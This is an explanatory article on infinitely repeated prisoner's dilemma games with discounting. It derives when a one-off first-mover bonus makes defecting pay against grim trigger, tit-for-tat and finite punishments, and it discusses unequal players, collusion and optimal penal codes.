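# When a One-Off Gain from Defecting Outweighs Later Losses: Discounted Repeated Games with a First-Mover Bonus

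## Repeated games and discounting: the background

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, and each can see what the other did before. Two firms that set prices every month play such a game, as do two hostile states that decide every year how much to spend on arms. Both sides would benefit from lasting restraint, but in any one round each does better by breaking it. Whoever breaks it first may also gain something extra, such as customers who switch before the rival can react. The other side then stops holding back, which leads to losses in later rounds.

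A player benefits from defecting only if the immediate gain outweighs the later losses. Game theorists compare the two using a discount factor, a number that reduces each payoff more the later it arrives. The calculation takes only a few lines once the single round and the players' threats are defined exactly.

### A single round

The standard model of a single round is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded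 two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story later, for an audience of psychologists.

Each player can cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess). The running example gives the four outcomes the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, a common choice in the literature that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his 1984 book on cooperation. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

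| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

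If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to predict B's choice or know B's payoffs. B can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

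In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters, but when the players meet repeatedly and payoffs add up, their sizes matter too. For instance, two players who take turns exploiting each other each get 5 in one round and 0 in the next. They average 2.5, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Many authors include the condition that R is at least half of T + S in the definition of the repeated game, so that cooperating in every round is at least as good for the pair as taking turns.

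### What a later payoff is worth now

When players repeat a single-round game, called the stage game, their moves can depend on what happened earlier. A player who defects may therefore lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. To measure that loss, one has to value a whole stream of payoffs.

Adding up a player's payoffs does not work if the game has no last round, because a stream of 3s and a stream of 1s both add up to infinity. Their long-run averages, 3 and 1, can be compared, but an average over endless rounds gives no weight to anything that happens once, so it is the wrong measure for a question about one-off gains. Even a bonus of a million for a single defection would not change the average. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, observe that under this criterion a player strictly prefers to deviate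 only if the deviation brings a gain in infinitely many periods.

With discounting, the one-off gain still counts. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff *t* rounds later has weight δ to the power *t*. In the running example δ is 0.9, so 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 now, and 3 points ten rounds from now are worth about 1.05.

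The discount factor δ can be read in two ways, the first as a measure of impatience. If payoffs are money, impatience comes from the interest a player pays on loans and earns on savings. Hamilton College's *Game Theory* lecture notes give the formula δ = 1/(1 + r) for an interest rate of r. At 5% per round, about 95.24 banked today grows to 100 by the next round, so δ is about 0.952. The rate has to match the length of a round. Players who meet daily and face 5% annual interest have a discount factor of about 0.9999 from interest alone, which is hardly any discounting.

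The other reading of the discount factor does not assume impatience. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a player who cares about the future as much as the present but knows that the game may end after any round. If another round follows with probability 0.9, a payoff of 3 in that round has an expected value of 2.7, the same as before. This continuation probability enters the sum just as the discount factor does. John Nash noticed the equivalence in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft of Flood's report. Some writers use the continuation probability to explain why customers tend to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones, because they expect to return to the local ones.

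When a game has both an interest rate and a chance of ending after each round, the two discounts multiply. With a 5% interest rate and a continuation probability of 0.9, the next round's 3 points have a nine in ten chance of arriving and are worth 3/1.05 today if they do. The combined discount factor is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. So a player can be fairly patient and still give later losses little weight, because the relationship may end before they arrive.

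The chance of another round has to stay the same no matter how many rounds the players have played. This excludes games with a known last round, where cooperation can unravel backwards from the end.

### Adding up an endless stream

Suppose both players cooperate for ever and δ is 0.9. The value of the stream to each of them today is

V = 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + 0.9³ × 3 + …

Everything after the first term is the same series again, one round later, and is therefore worth 0.9 × V. So V = 3 + 0.9V, which gives 0.1V = 3 and V = 30. The same steps with any payoff x and any discount factor below 1 give

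x + δx + δ²x + … = x / (1 − δ).

Mutual defection forever, at 1 per round, is worth 10. A stream that starts in the next round instead of this one is worth δ times as much, so the stream of 3s is worth 27 and the stream of 1s is worth 9.

On the continuation reading, each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average, and ten rounds at 3 points each make 30. On the impatience reading, the game never ends, but the first ten rounds account for about 19.5 of the 30 points, nearly two thirds.

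When δ is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects. Cooperating forever is worth 30 at δ = 0.9, 60 at 0.95 and 300 at 0.99. Combining the 0.9 continuation probability with the 5% interest rate lowers the value from 30 to 21. A small error in estimating δ for a real relationship can therefore change the answer a lot.

Discounting conventions vary a little between texts. Jackson and colleagues discount the first payoff as well, which would turn the 30 into 27. Fudenberg and Maskin multiply the whole sum by 1 − δ, which gives an average of 3 per round. Neither choice affects which of two streams is better, because it scales both by the same factor.

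### Strategies and believable threats

In a repeated game, a strategy specifies a player's move in the first round and after every possible history of play, including histories that could not occur if the player followed the strategy.

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat come up constantly. A player who uses grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. Nash described this strategy in the same comments on Flood's draft and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so a single defection draws a single defection in return. Tit-for-tat became famous when it won two computer tournaments that Axelrod organised, the second against entrants who all knew the results of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing scepticism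 about that success. Some of the success may have come from the particular set-up, since tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of fifty in a 2005-era rerun that stayed close to Axelrod's rules.

Both strategies deter defection through a threat to retaliate, which works only if the other player believes it. Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that such threats are credible. Suppose A always defects, and B plans to do the same, except that B will cooperate in reply if A cooperates in round fifteen. B's plan is a best response to A's because A never cooperates, so the exception never applies. If it did apply, B would get 0 by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting, without gaining anything in return.

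Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defended in a 1975 paper, rules such plans out. It requires that after every history, including those the players would never reach, no player could gain by departing from the strategy. A threat is therefore credible only if the player who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came.

In a repeated game with discounting, the one-shot deviation principle makes it enough to check single departures from a strategy, in which a player changes one move after some history and follows the strategy again from the next round on. If no single departure increases the player's payoff after any of the infinitely many possible histories, no combination of departures does either. This covers, for example, a player who defects now, goes back to cooperating in round four, and defects again in round nine.

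LSE's *Repeated Games*, a lecture summary from a game theory course, gives a short proof that runs roughly as follows. Suppose a plan of several departures does beat the strategy. If undoing the last departure removes the gain, that departure was profitable by itself. If the gain survives, we drop the last departure and repeat the test on the one before it. Eventually we reach a single departure that is profitable by itself.

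A plan with infinitely many departures has no last one, so the argument for such plans relies on discounting. Payoffs far in the future are worth so little today that a player can ignore them and still keep part of the gain from departing. In the running example, everything a player could earn from the stage game after the fiftieth round is worth at most about 0.26 today. Without discounting, the principle can fail. The LSE notes give the example of a single player who chooses *a* or *b* forever and receives 1 only if she picks *a* infinitely often. Always choosing *b* is a mistake, but no single switch to *a* would improve her result.

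In the simplest strategy pair, both players defect forever. At δ = 0.9, this is worth 10 to each player. A player who cooperates once and then returns to defecting gets 0 instead of 1 in the current round and the same 1s afterwards, for a discounted total of 9. This deviation loses one point after any history and at any discount factor. By the one-shot deviation principle, we don't need to check longer deviations, so mutual defection forever is subgame-perfect.

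The same arithmetic shows a flaw in grim trigger as usually worded. Suppose A defects by mistake in the first round. B will defect from the second round on, but B has not defected yet, so A, following the rule, cooperates in the second round and gets 0, when defecting would bring 1. The fix is to let a defection by either player, oneself included, end cooperation permanently. Both players then defect from the next round on, and neither has any reason to switch. The two versions behave identically as long as nobody defects. The break-even condition covers the one remaining check, whether a player gains by defecting when both have cooperated so far.

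A pair of tit-for-tat strategies is generally not subgame-perfect. If one player defects once, each keeps copying the other and they take turns defecting. The injured player would often do better by not retaliating.

### What patient players can sustain

The general result about threats of this kind goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), where "supergame" is an older word for an infinitely repeated game. Friedman showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that they all prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The players keep to the agreed actions until someone departs from them, and then play that stage-game equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman dealt explicitly only with Nash equilibria, but that these strategies are also subgame-perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, they amount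 to the amended grim trigger.

Friedman's theorem is one of the folk theorems, so called because the original result circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. In the general version, each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Patient players can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives everyone more than their minimum. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, for two players, this result holds with discounting and subgame perfection.

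In the running example the floor is 1. The worst B can do to A is defect, and A can always defect too, which gives each player 1. The stage game therefore allows no harsher punishment than permanent mutual defection. If that threat cannot sustain cooperation, no other threat can.

The theorems cover many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose A and B both cooperate, except that A defects in every third round. A then averages about 3.67 per round and B averages 2. Both averages are above 1, so patient players can sustain this pattern. B keeps cooperating in the rounds when A defects because deviating would lead to lower payoffs later. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

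*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) identifies this abundance as one of two weaknesses of the theory, which typically cannot rule out any combination of actions. The other is that the theory's predictions assume common knowledge of the exact discount factor, meaning that each player knows the number, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The paper therefore looks for strategies that are optimal for all high discount factors at once. For players weighing a one-off gain against later losses, the first weakness matters more. A calculation with δ can show that cooperation would hold if both players expected it, but if each expects the other to defect, mutual defection is also an equilibrium at the same δ and with the same payoffs.

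## The break-even sum with a first-mover bonus

At a discount factor of 0.9, mutual cooperation forever is worth 30 to each player, and mutual defection forever is worth 10. A player who defects first gets a single good round, followed by the worse stream instead of the better one. Whether this leaves the player better off depends on the payoff in that round, which the bonus increases. From here on, B is the bonus, and the two players are called Row and Column, after the sides of the payoff table.

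### What counts as the bonus

The first-mover bonus is an extra payoff that a player collects once, for defecting in a round in which the other player still cooperates. If both defect in the same round, neither gets it. Once someone has collected it, it is gone, and later rounds have the ordinary payoffs. As long as both have cooperated so far, a round looks like this, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
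|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 + B |
| **Row defects** | 5 + B, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two shops that have kept their prices high fit this description. The first to cut prices wins over some of the other's customers before the other can respond. If both cut prices on the same morning, no customer has a reason to switch.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose Column plays grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. If Row cooperates in every round, Row's payoffs add up to

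R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If Row defects now, Row gets T + B in this round. Column then defects in every later round, and Row's best reply is to do the same, so Row gets P from the next round on:

T + B + δP + δ²P + … = T + B + δP / (1 − δ).

Defecting pays if the second total is larger than the first. With the current round on the left and all later rounds on the right, this becomes

T − R + B > δ(R − P) / (1 − δ).

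The left side is the one-off gain, G. On the right, R − P is the per-round loss, L, and the factor δ/(1 − δ) converts a loss in every later round into a single amount today. So defecting pays exactly when

G > δL / (1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives G > δ(G + L). Defecting therefore pays when δ is below the break-even discount factor

δ* = G / (G + L) = (T − R + B) / (T − P + B).

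When δ equals δ*, the two totals are the same, and cooperating is still a best reply.

In the running example, G is 2 + B and L is 2. Without a bonus, δ* is 2/4, or 0.5. A bonus of 6 raises it to 8/10, or 0.8, and a bonus of 18 raises it to 20/22, or about 0.91. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation can therefore be sustained with a bonus of 6 but not with one of 18. The discounted totals give the same result, since cooperating is worth 30, while defecting is worth 5 + 6 + 9 = 20 with the smaller bonus and 5 + 18 + 9 = 32 with the larger one.

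Row defects immediately in this derivation, but the threshold is the same for a defection planned for later. Slantchev (2004), in the lecture notes *Game Theory: Repeated Games*, shows this for a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which the first defection can come after any number of cooperative rounds. Waiting shrinks the gain and the losses by the same factor, so the threshold in that game is 1/2 whenever the defection comes. Waiting does make a profitable defection less profitable, so a player who can gain by defecting does best to do it at once. With a bonus of 18, defecting now brings 2 points more than cooperating forever, but defecting ten rounds from now brings a gain worth only about 0.7 today.

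The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Against grim trigger, a player then gets 1/(1 − δ) by cooperating and 1 + g by defecting, where g is the rescaled gain, so the threshold is g/(1 + g). With a bonus, g is G/L. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, 1/(1 − δ) is also the expected number of rounds, so cooperation holds if the game lasts at least 1 + G/L rounds on average. A bonus of 16 makes G nine times L, so the game has to last at least ten rounds on average, which it just does when δ = 0.9.

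If δ reflects impatience, δ/(1 − δ) equals 1/r, where r is the interest rate per round. Defecting is then worthwhile when rG is greater than L, meaning that the interest on the one-off gain exceeds the loss in each round. A gain of 18 at 11.1% yields 2 per round, which equals Row's loss. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, solves for the interest rate in a game with payoffs of 10 for defecting on a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The break-even rate is 100% per round, so Rasmusen concludes that defecting is not much of a temptation unless the players are extremely impatient. This would not hold with a large bonus, because an extra 45 points would raise the gain from 5 to 50 and lower the break-even rate to 10%.

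Economists still use the same threshold to study collusion, where firms hold back from competing to keep profits high. In *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution*, Escrihuela-Villar (2026) examines how the threshold changes when buyers can more easily replace one firm's product with the other's. Closer substitutes make the punishment harsher, because open competition leaves the firms a smaller share of their collusive profit. They also increase what a firm gains by breaking the agreement, and this effect is larger, so collusion becomes harder to sustain. In one case Escrihuela-Villar computes, the threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.90 as the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how readily buyers switch) rises from 2 to 5. G then goes from about twice L to about nine times L.

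### How large a bonus cooperation can survive

If δ is given, the same condition can be solved for the bonus. The largest one at which cooperating is still at least as good as defecting is

tolerated bonus = δL / (1 − δ) − (T − R).

For the running example this gives:

| Discount factor | Expected rounds | Equivalent interest rate | Later losses, valued today | Tolerated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
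| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1% | 18 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.3% | 38 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0% | 198 | 196 |

The tolerated bonus is about twelve times as large at 0.99 as at 0.9, although the discount factor is only a tenth higher. This is because the distance between δ and 1 falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the expected number of rounds from 10 to 100. Each additional expected round adds one more loss of 2 points, so the bonus can be 2 points larger without undermining cooperation. In this example, the tolerated bonus is always twice the expected number of rounds, minus 4.

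This makes the tolerated bonus hard to estimate when players are patient. If we know only that δ lies between 0.93 and 0.97, the tolerated bonus could be anywhere from about 25 to 63. With a continuation probability of 0.9, adding 5% interest lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.86 and the tolerated bonus from 16 to 10.

The stage-game payoffs affect the tolerated bonus to very different degrees. At δ = 0.9, raising T by one point lowers the tolerated bonus by 1, because the defector gets T only once. Raising P by one point lowers it by 9, because the defector gets P in every round of the punishment. Raising R by one point increases it by 10, of which 9 come from later rounds and 1 from the current round. A one-point change to a single payoff would therefore protect cooperation in this game most if it raised R, and would do very little if it lowered T.

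The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the break-even formula. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, attributes this to the assumption that each player is certain the other follows a cooperative strategy. Players who are unsure of each other would have to consider S. Risk dominance, a stricter test for this case, includes it.

### When the bonus differs from a larger temptation

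T and B appear in the break-even sum only as T + B, so a game with T = 5 and a bonus of 6 has the same threshold, 0.8, as a game with T = 11 and no bonus. This is because grim trigger allows only one round of exploitation, so it doesn't matter whether a payment would have been available again.

The difference between a higher T and a one-off bonus matters once a player can defect on a cooperator more than once. Suppose the players take turns exploiting each other, as two tit-for-tat players do after a single defection. With T = 11, they average 5.5 each per round, well above the 3 from mutual cooperation, so steady cooperation is no longer the best they can do as a pair. With T = 5 and a bonus of 6, only one player gets the bonus, in the first round, so the long-run average is still 2.5. At δ = 0.9, taking turns is worth a combined 110 in the game with the higher T and 56 in the game with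 the bonus, while cooperation is worth 60 to the pair in both.

A bonus also stops being a temptation once someone has taken it. With a bonus of 18 and δ = 0.9, cooperation in every round fails. But suppose both players expect Row to defect and Column to cooperate in the first round, then both to cooperate in every later round, with any other defection punished by permanent defection. After the first round the bonus is gone and the threshold returns to 0.5, so neither player gains by defecting later. Row gets 23 in the first round and 27 from the later ones, for a total of 50. Column gets 0 and then the same 27, which is more than the 10 it would get by also defecting in the first round. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium.

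If the 18 points were part of T instead, the arrangement would fail, because T would be 23 in every round and the temptation would be as strong in the second round as in the first. But the version with the bonus also has a problem, because each player would rather be Row. They would need a way to decide who gets 50 and who gets 27, and if both try to take the bonus, neither gets it.

### Other advantages of moving first

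In economics, "first-mover advantage" often refers to the leader's advantage in a Stackelberg game, which is different from the first-mover bonus discussed here. In a Stackelberg game, the leader chooses first, and the follower sees that choice and responds as well as possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a machine learning survey, explains that the leader can predict the response to every possible move and picks the move with the best result.

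A Stackelberg leader gains because the other player sees the move and reacts to it, while a defector collects the bonus because the other player has not reacted yet. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that this finding depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has one such equilibrium that stays close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. This debate does not apply to the bonus, because a defector doesn't need the victim to see the defection clearly and would prefer that the victim noticed late.

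Stackelberg leadership does not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the leader cooperates, the follower defects to get 5 instead of 3, leaving the leader with 0. If the leader defects, the follower defects too and the leader gets 1. The leader therefore defects, and the result is the same as when both players choose at once. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) describes this kind of leadership as notoriously unsuccessful in solving the dilemma.

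A leader who can commit to a strategy for the whole repeated game does better by promising not to defect first. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) analyzes a game with a fixed number of rounds, in which the leader commits to cooperate until the follower defects. The follower's best response is to cooperate until the last round, then defect. Over ten rounds, the leader gets 27, compared with 10 from defecting throughout, and the follower gets 32. Rasmusen describes the same pair of strategies and concludes that the game has a second-mover advantage.

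One player can also move first within each round, as in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second mover sees the first mover's choice before choosing. *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022) points out that the threshold is the same as with simultaneous moves and credits the formula to Friedman. After seeing the first mover cooperate, the second mover can still take T now and give up L in every later round. The first mover can't do this against a second mover who plays grim trigger, because the second mover responds to a defection in the same round. A first mover who defects therefore gets 1 immediately and never gets 5.

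Only the player who moves second in each round can collect the first-mover bonus, because only that player can defect against someone who has already cooperated. "First mover" here means the first player to stop cooperating.

### Unequal players

When players differ, each has a separate G, L and δ, and cooperation under grim trigger requires both to pass the test. Suppose the bonus is 10 and the other payoffs are as before, but Row has a discount factor of 0.95 and Column one of 0.8. Row would tolerate a bonus of up to 36, but Column only up to 6. Column therefore defects, and Row, foreseeing this, has no reason to cooperate either, however patient. Cooperation can also fail when the players are equally patient but only one of them can collect a large enough bonus. With both discount factors at 0.9, a bonus of 20 for Column alone ends cooperation.

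So the more tempted or less patient player determines whether cooperation can last, provided that both know which player that is. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study the case where they don't. Their stage game has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which gives a discount factor threshold of 1/3. If both discount factors are common knowledge, grim trigger is an equilibrium exactly when both are at least 1/3. If each player knows only their own, a patient player may still defect because the other is probably impatient, or because the other probably believes the first player is impatient, and so on without end.

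Maor and Solan reduce this endless list to a few conditions. Full cooperation requires both players to pass the threshold and each to think it likely enough that the other will cooperate. For the strategies to form an equilibrium, a player who does not cooperate must also think it likely enough that the other won't. The probability needed to cooperate is lower for a player with a higher discount factor, because a more patient player has more to lose if cooperation never starts. Patience well above the threshold is therefore useful, though it would make no difference if everyone knew everyone's discount factor.

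Maor and Solan show why players may be unable to reveal their patience in the first round by cooperating if they pass the threshold and defecting if they don't. A patient player who thinks the other is probably impatient would rather defect in that round than risk being exploited, so defecting no longer reliably shows that a player is impatient.

When one player is too impatient to cooperate, a more patient player can sometimes sustain cooperation by sharing some of the gains. In the example with discount factors of 0.95 for Row and 0.8 for Column, suppose Row pays Column 0.8 points at the end of every round in which both have cooperated. Column then gets 3.8 per round, worth 19 in total, which just meets the break-even condition because defecting is also worth 19 (15 now and 4 from later rounds). Row keeps 2.2 per round, worth 44 in total, which is still more than the 34 from defecting.

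Firms can do the same through their market shares. Obara and Zincenko (2017) show in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* that, in price competition, collusion is possible if and only if the *average* discount factor exceeds a threshold. Suppose two firms sell the same product and share a monopoly profit of 1 per round. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. A firm with share *s* therefore keeps to the agreement if s/(1 − δ) is at least 1, that is, if its share is at least 1 − δ.

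Firms with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8 need market shares of at least 0.7 and 0.2. These add up to 0.9, so the firms can collude, although an equal split would lead the less patient firm to defect. With two firms, the required shares add up to no more than 1 whenever the discount factors average at least 0.5. If undercutting also brought a bonus equal to one round's full profit, each firm would need twice the share, and the average would have to be at least 0.75.

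The shares can change over time. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a path on which the less patient firms start with the largest part of the market and gradually cede it to the more patient ones. This gives each firm more of the profit when that firm values it most. However, it is possible only where players can divide the gains. Two hostile states that hold back on arms may have nothing comparable to trade, in which case cooperation still depends on the weaker of their two incentives to cooperate.

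### What passing and failing mean

If a player fails the test, no other threat can sustain cooperation in every round either. For some payoffs, though, mutual defection is still not the only equilibrium, contrary to what Ghidoni and Suetens state. In the running example without a bonus, two players can keep taking turns exploiting each other if the discount factor is at least 0.25, while steady cooperation needs at least 0.5. The player whose turn it is to be exploited gets 0 now but 5 in the next round, and would get 1 in every round from then on by refusing. Dal Bó and Fréchette acknowledge such cases but set them aside when they compare their threshold with experimental data.

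If both players pass the break-even test, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. With a bonus of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, both players pass comfortably, but they get 30 each if both expect cooperation and 10 each if both expect defection. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, many people defected in games where cooperation passed the test.

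## How long and how credible the punishment is

At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation in the running example survives a bonus of up to 16, but only if Column would punish Row for ever. Most retaliation is temporary. Price wars stop, and states that have broken one arms agreement often negotiate another. The defector loses less from a shorter punishment, so it deters defection only when the bonus is smaller. Column may be unwilling to carry out even a short punishment if it hurts Column too.

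### Punishments that end

Suppose that after a defection both players defect for N rounds and then go back to cooperating. Row's one-off gain is still G = T − R + B, but Row now loses L = R − P in only N later rounds. A permanent loss is worth δL/(1 − δ) today. The part of it that falls after round N is the same stream delayed by N rounds, so it is worth δ^N times as much. Subtracting that part leaves

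later losses = Lδ(1 − δ^N) / (1 − δ),

and the tolerated bonus is this amount minus T − R. For the running example, with a more patient pair of players for comparison:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Later losses at δ = 0.9 | Tolerated bonus at δ = 0.9 | Tolerated bonus at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | none | none |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 16.9 |
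| 20 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 34.1 |
| For ever | 18 | 16 | 196 |

One round of punishment does not deter defection, even without a bonus. Row gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 a round later, but the later loss counts for less. Slantchev gets the same result in a game where G and L are also equal, and finds that two rounds are enough once δ reaches about 0.62. As the punishment gets longer, the threshold falls towards 0.5, the threshold for grim trigger. Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", fails for the same reason, because two players who use it defect together for only one round after a defection and then cooperate again. At δ = 0.9, this leaves the defector 0.2 points ahead.

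Because of discounting, each extra round of punishment adds less than the one before. At δ = 0.9, a bonus of 6 requires 6 rounds of punishment, a bonus of 10 requires 11, and a bonus of 15 requires 28. No finite number of rounds is enough for a bonus of 16.

Patience helps less when the punishment ends, as the last column of the table shows. With five rounds of punishment, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the tolerated bonus only from 5.4 to 7.7. Even without discounting, the tolerated bonus could not exceed 8, because five losses of 2 points total only 10. So evidence that a player cares about the distant future is little help in predicting whether that player will resist a large bonus, unless the punishment would also last into the distant future.

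When cooperation resumes, the bonus is gone and Row can gain only the ordinary 2 points by defecting, which two or more rounds of punishment deter at δ = 0.9. If the bonus instead returned each time cooperation resumed, the condition would be the same. By the one-shot deviation principle, a player who can't gain by taking the bonus once can't gain by taking it repeatedly.

Longer punishments deter more, but they also do more harm when a player defects by mistake. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection lowers the value of the remaining game from 30 to 10 for both players. With five rounds of punishment, it falls only to about 21.8. Players who expect accidents therefore have a reason to use the shortest punishment that still deters defection. When the bonus is large, that punishment has to be longer, so accidents do more harm.

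### Tit-for-tat and the single raid

Against tit-for-tat, Row decides how long the punishment lasts. Column defects once for each of Row's defections and cooperates again one round after Row does. Row can therefore defect in every round, alternate between defecting and cooperating, or defect once and cooperate from then on.

Without a bonus, defecting for good brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, just as it does against grim trigger, so it pays only if δ is below 0.5. Alternating brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ), which is the same as (R + δR)/(1 − δ²). Alternating therefore pays when T + δS is greater than R + δR, or

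δ < (T − R) / (R − S) = 2/3.

Axelrod's condition for tit-for-tat combines the two tests. Cooperating is a best reply if δ is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). In the running example these thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so δ has to be at least 2/3, and 0.9 is well above that.

A one-off bonus changes which of Row's plans is best. Row can defect once to take the bonus, accept the sucker's payoff in the next round while Column retaliates, and cooperate from then on. Compared with steady cooperation, Row gains 2 + B now and loses R − S = 3 in the next round, which is worth 2.7 today. So this plan is better than steady cooperation whenever B is greater than 0.7.

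With a bonus of 6, for instance, the raid brings Row 11 in the first round, 0 in the second, and 3 per round after that. The later rounds are worth 24.3 today, so the total is 35.3, which is 5.3 more than the 30 from steady cooperation. Defecting for good against the same opponent is worth only 20, so someone who compared just the two permanent options would wrongly conclude that cooperation was safe.

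Greater patience hardly helps tit-for-tat, because the largest bonus it can withstand is 3δ − 2, which never exceeds 1. A bonus of 1 therefore makes defection profitable against tit-for-tat at every discount factor below 1, including values at which grim trigger would withstand a bonus of several hundred. Tit-for-tat works in Axelrod's setting because the gain from one defection is about as large as the loss from one retaliation, but a large bonus makes the gain exceed the loss.

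### Whether the victim would retaliate

The analysis so far has assumed that Column carries out every threat automatically. But Column must first notice the defection, still be strong enough to punish it, and want to do so. The last condition is the hardest to establish.

The punishment in the amended grim trigger is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. Slantchev points out that a punishment of fixed length is also credible, since a player who cooperates before it ends loses a point without shortening it.

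Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is generally not credible. If Row has just defected once, retaliating starts a cycle of alternating defections worth about 26.3 to Column, while ignoring the defection restores cooperation at once and is worth 30. Retaliating is at least as good as ignoring the defection only if δ is at most 2/3, but cooperating in the first place requires δ to be at least 2/3.

Tit-for-tat also fails after a round in which both players defected. Under the strategy, both then keep defecting, which is worth 10 to each. If Column instead cooperates once, Row copies that move, and Column gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth about 23.7. Column would keep defecting only if δ were at most 1/4. No discount factor is both at least 2/3 and at most 1/4, so a pair of tit-for-tat players is never subgame-perfect in the running example.

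In Slantchev's game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, all these conditions hold only at δ = 0.5, where tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect. This result depends on the particular payoffs, and Slantchev notes that if the top payoff is 4 instead of 3, tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect for any δ.

### Punishments worse than permanent defection

If grim trigger fails to deter defection when the bonus is 18, a harsher threat might still work. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) gives a general way to search for one. The method is to find, for each player, the subgame-perfect equilibrium in which that player does worst. Abreu calls this collection of equilibria an optimal penal code. If the threat of moving to a player's worst equilibrium does not deter a defection by that player, no credible threat will.

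Abreu proves that players can sustain any equilibrium path with very few instructions, even though a strategy could prescribe a different response to every possible history. For two players there are three: the path they intend to follow, one punishment for Row and one for Column. Row gets the same punishment for every deviation, large or small. Abreu writes that there is "no need to 'make the punishment fit the crime.'" The punishment restarts if Row refuses to go along with it.

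The result concerns games with simultaneous moves. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, by Mailath and co-authors, gives examples with several moves in each round where the response has to depend on what the defector did as well as who defected.

Players can punish a deviation more harshly than by defecting forever when they can hurt each other more than they do in the one-round equilibrium. Suppose Row and Column had a third option, sabotage, which earns the saboteur 2 points less than defecting would and takes 20 points from the other player. Nobody would choose it in a single round, because defecting is always 2 points better, but it can still serve as a threat. After any deviation, both players sabotage for one round and then return to cooperation. If either departs from this plan, they repeat the round of sabotage.

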